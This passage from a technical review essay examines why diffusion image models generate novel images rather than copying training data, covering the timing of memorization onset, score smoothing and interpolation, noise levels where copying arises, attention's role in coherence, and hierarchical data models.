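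Marion and Wu also found, unexpectedly, that the distance between the generated and real distributions fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. In supervised learning, the term usually refers to the error on test data. Here the distance followed the same curve whether they measured it to the training images or to the test images, so a gap between the two can't explain the pattern. They checked whether the network learns different noise levels at different speeds, but found nothing that explained the rise. They point out a similar rise in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces, but did not see one in their own experiments on ImageNet.

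This pattern makes early stopping harder in practice, because a model's images can get worse during training even while its training error is low and it produces no copies.

### Extrapolating to a larger dataset

Bonnaire and colleagues' figure of 300 steps per image gives an estimate for datasets too large to test. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so copying would start after

300 × 1,280,000 ≈ 384 million steps

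A run of 2 million steps took about 50 hours on two GPUs. At that speed, it would take 400 days to reach the point where copying begins, even for a small network and tiny greyscale pictures.

The estimate assumes that the onset stays proportional to N for a dataset 39 times as large as any they tested, with the same network, optimizer and batch size. In a shorter extrapolation, Favero and colleagues fitted the onset on CIFAR-10 sets of up to 2,048 images and predicted it for 16,384 images to within 12%.

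The conclusion would hold even if the onset of copying were not quite proportional to the number of training images, N. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion transformers on artificial images and found that copying began after about 35 N^1.14 steps. Extrapolating from 1,024 images with this exponent would put the ImageNet onset about 2.7 times later than proportional scaling would.

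The number of steps per image matters much more, and it varies widely. It was about 110 in Wang and colleagues' experiments with 4,096 images. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images, they chose to stop after 8,192 steps, or one per image. At that rate, copying on a dataset the size of ImageNet could start after 1.28 million steps, fewer than Bonnaire and colleagues ran for their small networks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because fine-tuning starts from a network that already works well and adds a caption for each image. But they show that we can't predict when copying will start in one system just by taking the steps per image from another and multiplying by the number of images.

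### Large learning rates

The account so far says that training could reach the copying solution but takes too long. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, give a reason why it might never settle there. Near a minimum of the loss, consider one weight at distance w from its best value, where the loss has curvature h. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

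w′ = (1 − ηh) w

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature h is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 10 brings the weight to the minimum in one step. A curvature of 30 multiplies the distance by −2 at each step, so the weight overshoots further each time. A large learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in sharp minima, which have high curvature.

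The copying solution is sharp, meaning that small changes to the network's weights change the loss a lot. This is because, at low noise, the empirical optimal denoiser that the network must fit switches abruptly from one training image to the next.

Wu and colleagues studied one-dimensional data and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that at sufficiently low noise, if the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to σ², SGD has no stable minimum at which the network is arbitrarily close to the empirical optimal denoiser. In an experiment with ten training points in two dimensions, a network trained with a learning rate of 0.05 generated points close to the training data, but one trained with a rate of 2 did not.

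Avoiding the sharp minimum doesn't guarantee good samples. The theorem implies that the learned function must become smoother as the learning rate increases, until in the limit it is a straight line. The network trained with the high learning rate came close to generating samples from a Gaussian fitted to the training points, as a linear denoiser would, and a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs.

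The theorem also concerns where training can settle, but training for large image models usually stops before then. In Marion and Wu's learning-rate sweep, the test error eventually separated from the training error even at the highest rate, which was close to the point where training breaks down. Higher rates did improve the images before the errors separated, but the theorem doesn't cover this stage.

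### Is the absence of copying "largely resolved"?

Marion and Wu argue that early stopping, together with a delay before copying begins that is proportional to dataset size, "largely" resolves why large diffusion models don't copy. The evidence for this proportionality is strong. The relationship holds for U-Nets and transformers, for images and text, and with both SGD and Adam, and it has a mathematical explanation in simple models.

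But the architecture can determine whether a network copies even when the dataset stays the same, as Levine and Weiss found when they added one pooling layer to a U-Net. Marion and Wu couldn't test this because they deliberately used only U-Nets of one general design.

The two results could both hold if the extra layer reduces the number of steps per image needed for copying, and the standard U-Net would also copy if training continued. The onset of copying would then scale with dataset size, and the architecture would determine how early it occurs for a given dataset. Training both U-Nets many times longer would test this. If the standard one never copied, training time would not explain the difference.

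Some networks can't learn to copy however long they train, because their receptive fields are too small to compute the exact solution. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise expect that above some dataset size, which depends on the model, a network lacks the capacity to represent the exact solution and never copies. They distinguish this from the case in which a network could copy but hasn't trained long enough.

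Copying also depends on what the network receives besides the noisy image, as Gu and colleagues showed by giving each training image its own label. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) mathematically studies the case where every training image has a different condition, such as a label. The more information the condition contains, the smaller the network can be and still copy.

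They also trained U-Nets to produce 32 × 32 pixel faces from smaller versions. Given the 8 × 8 version of a training face, the network copied that face. Given the 8 × 8 version of a new face, it produced new images, but they were almost identical to one another. With 2 × 2 versions, the outputs were varied for both training faces and new ones. Results from models without such inputs may therefore be too optimistic for models that generate images from detailed descriptions.

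A single start time for copying also hides differences between images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models tend to memorize typical examples first. A model could therefore copy a few images while the overall percentage of copies is still close to zero.

Marion and Wu's claim is reasonable for large datasets and for flexible networks that need many training steps per image. It doesn't explain why the number of steps per image varies so much between systems.

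### What networks learn before they copy

Stopping training before the network starts copying ensures that its images are new, but not that it has learned the right distribution. Wang and colleagues separated the two by using images that follow a known rule. Each image has 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of equal size, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn, because a network has to use every pixel in a group to determine whether the group is valid.

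With 4,096 training images, the transformer learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. According to a fitted formula, copying began at around 460,000 steps, with little difference between group sizes. The networks had not learned the rule for groups of nine or more after a million steps. A random image has a 1 in 16 chance of satisfying the rule for groups of nine, and the networks beat chance only by copying.

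Copying can also begin before the network has learned the rule. This happened with groups of six pixels and 1,024 or 2,048 training images, so the network never reliably generated images that were both new and valid. With 4,096 images or more, copying started late enough for the network to learn the rule first. A larger dataset can therefore improve fidelity by giving the network more time to learn the rule before copying starts, but only if that time is long enough.

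Favero and colleagues studied a model trained on 1,024 strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules. Before it began to copy, the model had learned the lowest levels, which govern neighbouring symbols, but not the highest. The faces on which their two image networks agreed had a similar fault, with plausible parts that did not always fit together.

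## Why do fitting errors lead to sensible new images?

Only certain departures from the empirical optimal denoiser produce good new images. Chen proposes that trained networks learn a smoothed version of the exact score, and that sampling with this smoothed score produces images between the training images.

### Rounding off a jump

For the training set of −1 and +1, the exact score is (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ². At low noise, this score jumps from about −1/σ² just left of zero to about +1/σ² just right of it, so every sample moves to the training point on its side of zero.

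Chen replaces the jump with a gentle slope. The corresponding denoiser is

D(y; σ) = y/(1 − δ) when |y| < 1 − δ, and −1 or +1 otherwise

The number δ is the distance from each training point at which the slope begins. Chen lets it shrink with the noise, so that δ = κσ for a constant κ. On the slope, the sampling equation becomes

dy/dσ = −κy / (1 − κσ)

Its solution is proportional to 1 − κσ, so a sample at y ends at y/(1 − κσ). The table compares the two scores for κ = 2.

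| Position at σ = 0.1 | End point with the exact score | End point with the smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

We can expect such a slope because sharp bends are hard for networks to fit. For one-dimensional ReLU networks with one hidden layer, penalising large weights amounts to penalising the function's total bending, ∫|f″(y)| dy. At σ = 0.1, this integral is 20,000 for the exact score and 250 for the smoothed one. Smoothing loses little accuracy, because the slope begins two noise widths from each training point and noisy training data rarely land that far away. As σ falls, the extra denoising error approaches about 0.6% of the noise variance.

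Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, proves that, at low noise, a smoothed score of this form is within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the least bent function whose extra error, as a fraction of the noise variance, is below ε. For ε = 0.01, that factor is 1.8. In experiments, networks trained with weight decay learned almost exactly this shape, and Chen reports that stronger weight decay made the learned score smoother between the points.

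Chen starts the smoothed flow from noisy training data, and when κ = 2, only about 2% of these samples lie on the slope. The other 98% still end at −1 or +1. A smaller κ would put more samples on the slope, but the proof covers only extra errors below 1.5% of the noise variance, which requires κ to be at least about 1.9. The example therefore shows how a new sample can arise, but doesn't explain why nearly all of a real model's outputs are new.

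### Smoothing along the data

In more dimensions, smoothing could in principle leave samples stranded in the empty space around the data. Chen shows why this need not happen by placing the two training points at (−1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 0, …, 0). Along the first axis, the score is the same as before. Along every other axis i, it is

−yᵢ/σ²

This is already a straight line, so smoothing doesn't change it. The sampler shrinks these coordinates in proportion to σ, so the sample lands on the line through the training points, possibly between them. Stopping the exact flow early would also give outputs that differ from the training data, but only by noise in every direction.

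Chen's proof assumes that the training points are evenly spaced on a straight line. It measures how much a function bends by the worst case over all straight lines through the space, but weight decay penalises a different quantity in networks with many inputs. The connection between training and smoothing is therefore weaker here than in one dimension.

*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more general reason why smoothing follows the data. Suppose the training images lie on a flat surface in pixel space. Let a be the distance from the noisy image y to the surface, and bᵢ the distance along the surface to training image xᵢ. Then ‖y − xᵢ‖² = a² + bᵢ², and the log-density of noisy images is, up to a constant,

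−a²/2σ² + log Σᵢ exp(−bᵢ²/2σ²)

Smoothing replaces the log-density with its average over small random shifts of y. If the shifts average to zero, they add only a constant to the average of a², so the pull towards the surface stays the same. Smoothing therefore changes the score only through the second term, which depends only on the position along the surface. This means that smoothing the log-density in every direction has the same effect on the score as smoothing it along the surface alone. Smoothing the density itself would instead spread probability away from the surface.

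Natural images lie on a curved surface, so the straight path between two training points leaves that surface. Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle, and the generated samples formed a polygon with the training points at its corners. On a circle of radius 1, the sides of such a polygon stay within 0.08 of the circle for 8 points and within 0.02 for 16. Networks also interpolated between points on curved two-dimensional surfaces in spaces of up to 20 dimensions. They did this without weight decay, so ordinary training can be enough to smooth the score.

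### Which images to blend

The average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure, so interpolation is useful for images only if the network blends examples that are similar in the right ways.

*Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a sampler that interpolates between training images without a network. It averages the exact score over M slightly shifted copies of the noisy image. At low noise, the score at each copy points towards one training image, so the smoothed score points towards averages of M training images, with repeats allowed. For the training set of −1 and +1 with M = 4, the possible averages are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle three are new. For photographs, however, nothing in this procedure ensures that the average looks like a photograph.

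*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* tests how much the choice of images matters. The researchers flattened the weights in the exact solution, so that the nearest training image no longer dominated, and trained networks on the result. On images of 1,000 pet cats and 200 caracals, which are long-eared wild cats, an ordinary network copied its training images, while one trained with flattened weights generated new animals, including a grey one with a caracal's face and short ears.

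One experiment on CIFAR-10 applied strong smoothing over the 100 nearest neighbours of each training image. Choosing the neighbours by pixel distance raised FID from 6.5 with ordinary training to 50.8, while choosing them by the features of an image classifier raised it only to 8.0. The networks blended pixel values in both cases, so only the choice of neighbours differed.

So smoothness alone can't explain good images. Something must also determine which examples influence one another, as the patch formulas do by comparing small neighbourhoods instead of whole pictures.

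### What training leaves undetermined

In the two-point example, noisy training data occasionally land on the slope, so smoothing increases the loss slightly. For images, the network almost never trains in the gaps between the shells of noisy training data, so it can learn almost any function there without increasing its loss.

A single model can both copy training images and generate new ones, depending on where sampling starts, because networks match the exact solution only on the shells. Song and colleagues added noise to ImageNet training images and had a large transformer remove it. The model returned the original image when it started from times up to about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. When models of this kind start from pure noise, they leave the shells and generate new images.

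To test whether this freedom matters, Song and colleagues separated two purposes that the training set normally serves. One set of images defined the exact solution that the network had to learn, and a second set, which contained the first, supplied the noisy inputs. The network generated new images when the two sets were the same, but copied images from the first set when the second was much larger. This happened with every architecture they tried, even though the function the networks had to learn was unchanged.

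The experiment is good evidence that a network needs freedom between the shells to generate new images. But the copying is not surprising, because the additional inputs explicitly trained the network to return a few images from many more places. The experiment doesn't explain why this freedom leads to sensible new images, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear.

They do give evidence that architecture and training methods affect it. At the same error on the shells, networks with more convolution had better FID than transformers, though transformers reached a lower error with the same computation. A training method called REPA trains the network's internal features to match those of an existing image-recognition model. It hardly changed the outputs on the shells but greatly changed them elsewhere and improved FID.

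Song and colleagues suggest that both convolution and REPA help because they make a network respond similarly to images that look alike to people. This would also explain why neighbours chosen by features blended better than those chosen by pixels. They tested the general hypothesis only on two-dimensional toy data.

### The noise levels where copying starts

Dodson and colleagues asked which noise levels determine whether a model copies its training data. They trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000, then combined them in one sampler. The table shows what percentage of 256 outputs were copies.

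| Noise levels at which the other network takes over | Copies, starting with the 1,000-image network | Copies, starting with the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels mattered. At low noise, even the network trained on 1,000 images hardly ever turned a noisy test image into a copy of a training image, unlike the empirical optimal denoiser.

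Dodson and colleagues explain this with two quantities. The posterior weight is the largest weight that the exact solution gives to any training image, averaged over noisy training images. Shell coverage is the probability that a noisy new image falls on the shell of some training image. At high noise, coverage is high but no single image dominates, so fitting the exact solution does not lead to copying. At low noise, one image dominates but coverage is low, so the network has learned little about how to treat new inputs. At intermediate noise, both can be high, and the network learns to return training images in regions where noisy new images also fall.

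To test this, they trained a network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 car pictures and left out noise levels from σ = 1 to 5. Copies fell from 78.8% to 0.7% of outputs, and FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35. The sampler still had to pass through the missing levels, where the network presumably relied on what it had learned at neighbouring ones. On 1,024 small greyscale faces, leaving out a similar range reduced copying from 75% to 9%.

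This range agrees with results from a hybrid sampler. When Bertrand and colleagues moved the sampler's switch to the network from time 0.2 to 0.4, its outputs changed from new images to near-copies. At time t, the sample is a mixture of t parts image and 1 − t parts noise, so its noise level is σ = (1 − t)/t. The two times therefore correspond to σ = 4 and σ = 1.5, if both groups scale pixel values the same way. The experiments used training sets of different sizes, so the close match may be partly luck.

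### Why isolated images are copied more

Smoothing has more to work with where training images are close together. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, develop this into a theory of which images a model copies. Their "local coverage" of a point x is the probability that an image from the true distribution lies within a distance h of x:

p(x) = P(‖X − x‖ < h)

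This differs from shell coverage, which concerns noisy images and a particular training set. Of N training images, an average of N p(x) lie within distance h of x, and the probability that none do is (1 − p(x))^N. If p(x) is 1 in 10,000, the chance that none do is about 90% with 1,000 training images but less than 1 in 20,000 with 100,000.

Merger and Goldt study the limit of large d, where d is the number of dimensions and N grows as e^(αd). Local coverage typically shrinks as e^(νd), where ν is negative and depends on x. If ν is greater than −α, the neighbourhood of x contains a huge number of training images, and their average gives a smooth estimate of the density. If ν is less than −α, the neighbourhood is almost certainly empty, and the estimated density consists of isolated peaks at training images. A single model can therefore copy in some regions and generate new images in others.

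The theorem concerns density estimates that count training points within a fixed distance h, and it applies to diffusion models only by analogy. The exact solution at noise level σ resembles such an estimate, with h determined by σ. But sampling reduces σ to zero, so the neighbourhood of any new image eventually contains no training points. The theory therefore applies only if the network stops following the exact solution at some noise level, and it does not explain why this happens or at which level.

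In their experiments, Merger and Goldt used the average squared distance from each training image to its ten nearest neighbours as a substitute for local coverage. They did not test the threshold. U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 copied isolated images more often than those in dense regions, and copying disappeared first in the dense regions as the training set grew. The change was gradual, however, whereas the transition in the theory is sharp.

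The same pattern appeared between classes. The networks copied images of cars and trucks more than images of aeroplanes and ships, which often have similar blue backgrounds. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without them.

The one-third rule for detecting copies may exaggerate the effect. An output 2 units from its source counts as a copy if the next training image is 7 units away, but not if that image is 5 units away. So equally accurate reproductions are more likely to count as copies in regions where training images are sparse. Merger and Goldt compared their results with real test images, which showed almost no such trend. This doesn't rule out the problem, because test images are not near-copies.

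Their finding also seems to conflict with *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, which reports that models memorize typical images first. Both could be right if a model copies typical images first but copies isolated ones most by the end of training. Tracking both groups throughout training would test this.

### Do noisy training targets help?

Another proposal is that the training procedure creates useful errors. When a network trains on a noisy image y, its target is the one clean image that y came from, not the weighted average that minimises the loss. Similar inputs can therefore have different targets, which the network has to average. In the two-point example, the variance of the target is 1 − D(y; σ)², which is 1 midway between the points and, at low noise, nearly zero close to either point.

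*Generalization through variance* (Vastola, 2025) argues that this variance affects which new images a model generates. A network sees a finite number of noisy examples, so the variation does not average out completely. The remaining errors are largest in the boundary regions between training images. Vastola calculates the average result of many models, each trained on a different random sample of noisy examples. In linear models and very wide networks with lazy training, the errors act like extra noise during sampling, and the generated distribution tends to resemble the training data with its gaps filled in.

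The network's features also affect the result. With four training points at the corners of a square, some linear models filled in the sides and others formed a cross, depending on their features and the square's orientation. In the simplest version of the theory, the extra noise can even leave fewer samples in the gaps, because it drives them out faster.

Bertrand and colleagues dispute that this matters for images. On CIFAR-10, the exact solution points to a single training image so early in sampling that the target hardly varies after that. They also trained networks with less noisy targets. For each noisy image, they computed a weighted average of the clean image it came from and up to 999 others chosen at random. FID on CIFAR-10 and CelebA did not get worse for either training or test images, and improved slightly as they averaged over more images.

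This is good evidence against the idea that image models need noisy targets at high noise, where many training images have similar weights and averaging over 1,000 of them removes most of the variation. But the targets were not exact, and much of their variance remains in the transition. Only a handful of the 50,000 images have substantial weight there, and a random selection of 999 includes any given one of them only about 2% of the time, so the target is usually still the single original image. The transition is also close to the range of noise levels where copying starts.

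The comparison also relied on FID, which doesn't detect copying. A more decisive test would average over all 50,000 images throughout the transition and count copies directly.

The two results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Vastola's calculations cover simple models and data in one or two dimensions, where the targets vary over much more of the sampling path. Bertrand and colleagues show that this doesn't hold over most of the path for images, but they did not remove the variance at the stage where it could matter most.

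A stronger objection to Vastola's account is that two networks Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on separate photographs generated nearly the same new faces. Random errors would differ between the networks. Vastola replies that sampling averages these errors out over many steps. But if the errors were purely random, averaging them out would leave the exact flow, and each network would copy its own training set. The agreement on new faces must therefore come mainly from errors that both networks share.

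## How do networks with attention form coherent images?

The patch formulas make each small neighbourhood plausible, but they don't ensure that the neighbourhoods form a single object. Most image generators have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture directly.

### What attention changes

An attention layer describes each position p in the image by a list of features. It multiplies this list by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The weight that position p gives to position q is

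α(p, q) = exp(query_p · key_q / √d) / Σ_r exp(query_p · key_r / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The output at p is the average of all the values, with these weights. If an image had three positions and the scaled products for one query were 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The formula does not include the distance between p and q, so it violates the locality assumption. A pixel in one trouser leg can depend on every other leg, even at the end of sampling, when the patch formulas use neighbourhoods only a few pixels wide.

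Attention has a weaker effect on equivariance. Attention alone treats all positions alike, so rearranging its inputs rearranges its outputs in the same way. But Kamb and Ganguli note that diffusion transformers add a code for each position, which breaks this symmetry. In a U-Net with zero padding, attention can also carry information about the borders to the middle of the image.

### Objects within a patch mosaic

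To test how much of their theory still holds after these changes, Kamb and Ganguli compared the ELS machine with a publicly available CIFAR-10 U-Net that has attention layers. They reused the patch sizes fitted to their ResNet and adjusted nothing to fit the U-Net. Across 100 starting noises, the median r² was 0.77 for the ELS machine and 0.48 for the empirical optimal denoiser. The ELS machine gave the closer match in 95% of cases.

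They sorted the network's images into three classes by eye. Images in the first class were incoherent and strongly resembled the ELS machine's images. Those in the second showed a coherent object and looked little like the ELS machine's images, although the pixel values were still correlated. Images in the third and largest class were coherent and also resembled the ELS machine's less coherent ones. In this class, the network often seemed to cut a foreground object out of the patch mosaic and smooth the background around it.

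These images suggest that local rules determine much of the layout and that attention turns it into an object. But Kamb and Ganguli did not report how many images fell into each class. The Wiener filter also reached a similar r² on another U-Net with attention, and much of the agreement may therefore not come from patch matching.

### Adding an attention layer to the theory

Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, tried to extend the theory to a convolutional network that ends in one attention layer. Their network estimates the score at pixel p as

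g(patch(y, p)) + Σ_q α(p, q) g(patch(y, q))

where g is the convolutional part. To simplify the problem, they use the outputs of g directly as queries, keys and values.

Like Kamb and Ganguli, they look for the function g that minimises the training loss. Without attention, changing g for one kind of patch affects only the pixels at the centre of such patches. With attention, it also affects every pixel that gives weight to those patches. The condition for the minimum therefore has one part that makes g fit the local score, as before, and another that makes g help correct errors elsewhere in the image. The second part matters most for patches that receive a lot of attention.

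Finn and colleagues could not solve this condition in general. They obtained a formula by assuming that each pixel attends only to its best-matching patch, that different patches are statistically independent and that g averages to zero. The best output for a patch Φ is then the gradient, with respect to its centre pixel, of

log Σ_p [π(patch at p = Φ) + π(patch that p attends to = Φ)]

where π is the probability density of noisy patches. They interpret this as two forces on each patch, one towards the closest training patch and one towards a matching patch in the image being generated.

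The formula supports this idea less strongly than the two-part condition does. If patches were independent, one part of an image would contain no information about another, and attention would have nothing to coordinate. The final expression also depends only on Φ, so it gives a patch the same output regardless of the rest of the image.

Finn and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 2,048 images of 4 × 4 pixels. Each image consists of four blocks, and each block contains a pair of colours. The colours can pair up in three ways, such as red with green and blue with yellow, and all four blocks in an image must follow the same pairing. The table shows how often generated images obeyed this rule.

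| Model | Consistent images |
|---|---|
| Colour pairs chosen at random | 5.4% |
| Convolution only | 10.9% |
| Convolution and attention to the best match only | 21.6% |
| Convolution and attention without learned queries and keys | 25.4% |
| Convolution and ordinary attention | 64.0% |

Attention helped the network coordinate the blocks, but the largest improvement came from learned queries and keys, which the derivation leaves out. The convolutional layers also processed each block separately, so the network without attention could not coordinate blocks. A convolutional network with a wider receptive field might have learned the rule without attention.

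The test doesn't show whether attention produces images that are both consistent and new. If the two colours always fill a block in the same layout, there are at most 3 × 4⁴ = 768 valid images, and 2,048 random training images would include more than 90% of them. Finn and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and plan to extend it to U-Nets and natural images.

### Local attention in transformers

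Transformers can use the whole image in every layer, but trained ones rely heavily on nearby pixels. An and colleagues studied diffusion transformers that treat every pixel of a 32 × 32 image as a separate patch. The eigenvectors of the transformers' Jacobians were sparse and irregular and lacked the harmonic patterns found in U-Nets, whether the transformers were trained on 10 images or 100,000.

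The attention weights changed with the amount of data. In a transformer trained on 10 images, every output position attended to nearly the same combination of inputs. When the transformer was trained on 100,000 images, each position attended mainly to its neighbours.

To test whether this locality helps, An and colleagues restricted some of the 12 attention layers to small square windows. They trained networks with and without the restriction for 400,000 steps on six collections of photographs. Restricting the first six layers reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on all six collections. The table gives FID (lower is better) for the smaller of their two architectures.

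| Attention layers with windows | CelebA, 10,000 images | CelebA, 100,000 images | ImageNet, 10,000 images | ImageNet, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| First six, 3 to 13 pixels wide | 8.5 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| First nine, 3 to 7 pixels wide | 7.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| Last six, 3 to 13 pixels wide | 18.1 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 17.6 |

With 10,000 training images, restricting the early layers improved FID, and the stronger restriction improved it more. With 100,000 images, the stronger restriction made FID worse. A built-in preference for nearby pixels seems to help when there are too few images to learn from, but to hurt when there are enough.

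Locality alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the bottom row, windows in the last six layers nearly doubled FID on the smaller set of faces, possibly because the early layers could still use the whole picture to identify a training image.

An and colleagues did not count copies. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the early windows may have delayed overfitting without preventing it.

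### Which patches a transformer needs

Distance is only a rough guide to which parts of an image help a network denoise a given patch. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) looked for better guides in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*. They hid most of an image from a trained transformer, chose one patch for it to denoise, and revealed the other patches in order of a score. They measured how quickly the error approached its value for the full image. The scores came from the attention weights for that image, attention averaged over many images, or the rules behind the patch formulas, such as distance and covariance.

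At low noise, using attention for the particular image to choose patches worked best. The advantage was clear when the transformer received only 32 patches, out of 256 in the ImageNet test. At high noise, choosing the nearest patches worked as well or better, especially on ImageNet, perhaps because heavy noise hides the content needed for attention to be a useful basis for choosing.

The patch formulas can't adapt to the image in this way, which may be one reason they match networks with attention less closely.

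This result seems to conflict with An and colleagues' report that attention maps hardly changed from one image to another, but small changes in attention could still affect which patches rank highest. The transformers also differed. Each position was a single pixel in An and colleagues' models and a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in Kang and colleagues' ImageNet models.

A ranking of patches from a model with 131 million parameters also worked for another with 459 million. Kang and colleagues suggest that which patches are informative depends on the images, so different networks can use the same ones. This agrees with the view that locality comes largely from image statistics.

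Another experiment separated the weights that select patches (the queries and keys) from those that determine what the network does with them. The researchers fine-tuned face models on animal faces and stylised portraits, then copied some of the changed weights back into the original models. The pictures stayed closer to the original faces when only the queries and keys were copied, and looked more like the fine-tuning images when the other attention weights and the layers that follow attention were copied instead. Rules about which parts of a face depend on one another may therefore remain useful when the appearance of those parts changes.

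Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. Their scores average attention over all layers, so the scores don't show how any one layer combines the patches it receives.

### When distant attention matters

A more direct test is to remove distant attention from a trained model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, using DiT-XL, a transformer that generates images of a requested ImageNet class. Without retraining the model, they let each patch attend only to patches within a given radius.

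When the researchers asked for a golden retriever and limited attention to a radius of three patches throughout sampling, the model produced several small dogs that merged into one another, each about as large as the attention radius. They compare these pictures to Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics. The model supplies the class label to every patch separately, which probably explains why each region formed its own dog.

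The model needed distant attention for only part of the process. On a time scale where 1 is pure noise and 0 is a clean image, full attention between 0.7 and 0.2, with local attention before and after, produced a coherent image of a dog. The reverse arrangement was worse. A shorter interval of full attention worked best when centered near 0.4.

This is good evidence that attention between distant patches joins local features into one object, and it extends Hu and colleagues' finding on handwritten digits to a large transformer. But DiT-XL had never trained with restricted attention, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar restriction itself. Information could still cross the image in short steps over several layers, though, so the experiment probably understates how much the model depends on distant patches.

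The interval roughly matches the period in which the model determines the picture's class. When the researchers added noise to finished images and let the model remove it without a class label, the class usually stayed the same up to a time of about 0.5 and often changed beyond that.

### New animals from old parts

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) used the same procedure of adding and removing noise to see what remains of an image when its class changes. They applied it to 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model that receives no class label.

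With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. Around halfway through the noising process, the class changed abruptly, but some parts of the old picture remained. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa.

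To measure this, the researchers ran 10,000 original images and their altered versions through an image classifier. Its early layers respond to simple local features, while its late layers respond to whole objects. The similarity between the two versions fell smoothly in the early layers but dropped sharply in the last ones. After the drop, the two versions were most similar in the early layers, as expected if the diffusion model builds new objects from existing parts.

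With enough noise, the empirical optimal denoiser would simply replace the leopard with another training photograph.

Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, reported that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree and support their view with a model of data called the random hierarchy model. In this model, a class label expands into s symbols, each of which expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in m ways, so the rules allow only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all strings of s symbols.

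Because the rules form a tree, the probability of every symbol given the noisy data can be calculated exactly. A simpler approximation shows why the class changes so abruptly. Let p be the probability that the calculation assigns to the correct symbol at one level. Working upwards from the data, the probability at the next level is about

p′ = (p^s + f c (1 − p^s)) / (p^s + f (1 − p^s)), with c = (m − 1)/(mv − 1)

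The table applies this formula repeatedly with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2.

| Levels above the data | Starting at p = 0.40 | Starting at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Above a threshold of about 0.29, neighbouring symbols correct one another's errors, and the class becomes almost certain. Below it, the errors accumulate until the probability is no better than chance (1/32). A small increase in noise can therefore erase the class. This threshold exists only if sf is less than 1, because otherwise too many strings are valid for the rules to reveal errors.

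The lowest symbols have no such threshold. Each symbol's noisy value still provides some evidence about the original symbol, so many can remain after the class is lost and become part of an example of a different class.

This calculation assumes the denoiser already has the correct rules, so it explains how a model that generalizes can recombine features, but not how a network learns to do so from a finite training set.

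### Longer combinations take more data

*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples a network needs to learn the rules. Different strings that come from the same symbol are like synonyms, because they occur in the same contexts. A network can learn that two strings are interchangeable from how each correlates with the symbols around it, and then treat them as one unit when learning the next level.

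These correlations become weaker at higher levels. At level ℓ, their typical size is 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), while random variation in a training set of N examples is about 1/√(v²mN). Setting the two equal gives the number of examples at which the correlations become detectable:

N ≈ v m^(ℓ+1)

Each extra level therefore multiplies the required data by m. With s = 2 and m = 4, doubling the sequence length adds one level and requires four times as many examples, so the required data grows as the square of the length. This is far slower than exponential growth.

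Convolutional U-Nets trained on such data followed the predicted scaling, learning the local rules from fewer examples than the global ones.

To look for the same order of learning in photographs, the researchers trained a U-Net with attention on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. At first it generated textures, then vague regions of colour. After 10,000 training steps, it generated recognisable parts that did not form consistent objects. It had seen each image at most once by then, so copying cannot explain this failure. Later in training, it generated well-defined objects in coherent scenes.

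A comparison using another image classifier supports this impression. As training went on, the generated images matched real ones first in the classifier's early layers and later in its deeper layers. But this experiment varied training time, not the number of training photographs, so it doesn't test the formula for the amount of data. No one knows what v, m or the levels would be for photographs, either.

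### Do hierarchies complete the patch account?

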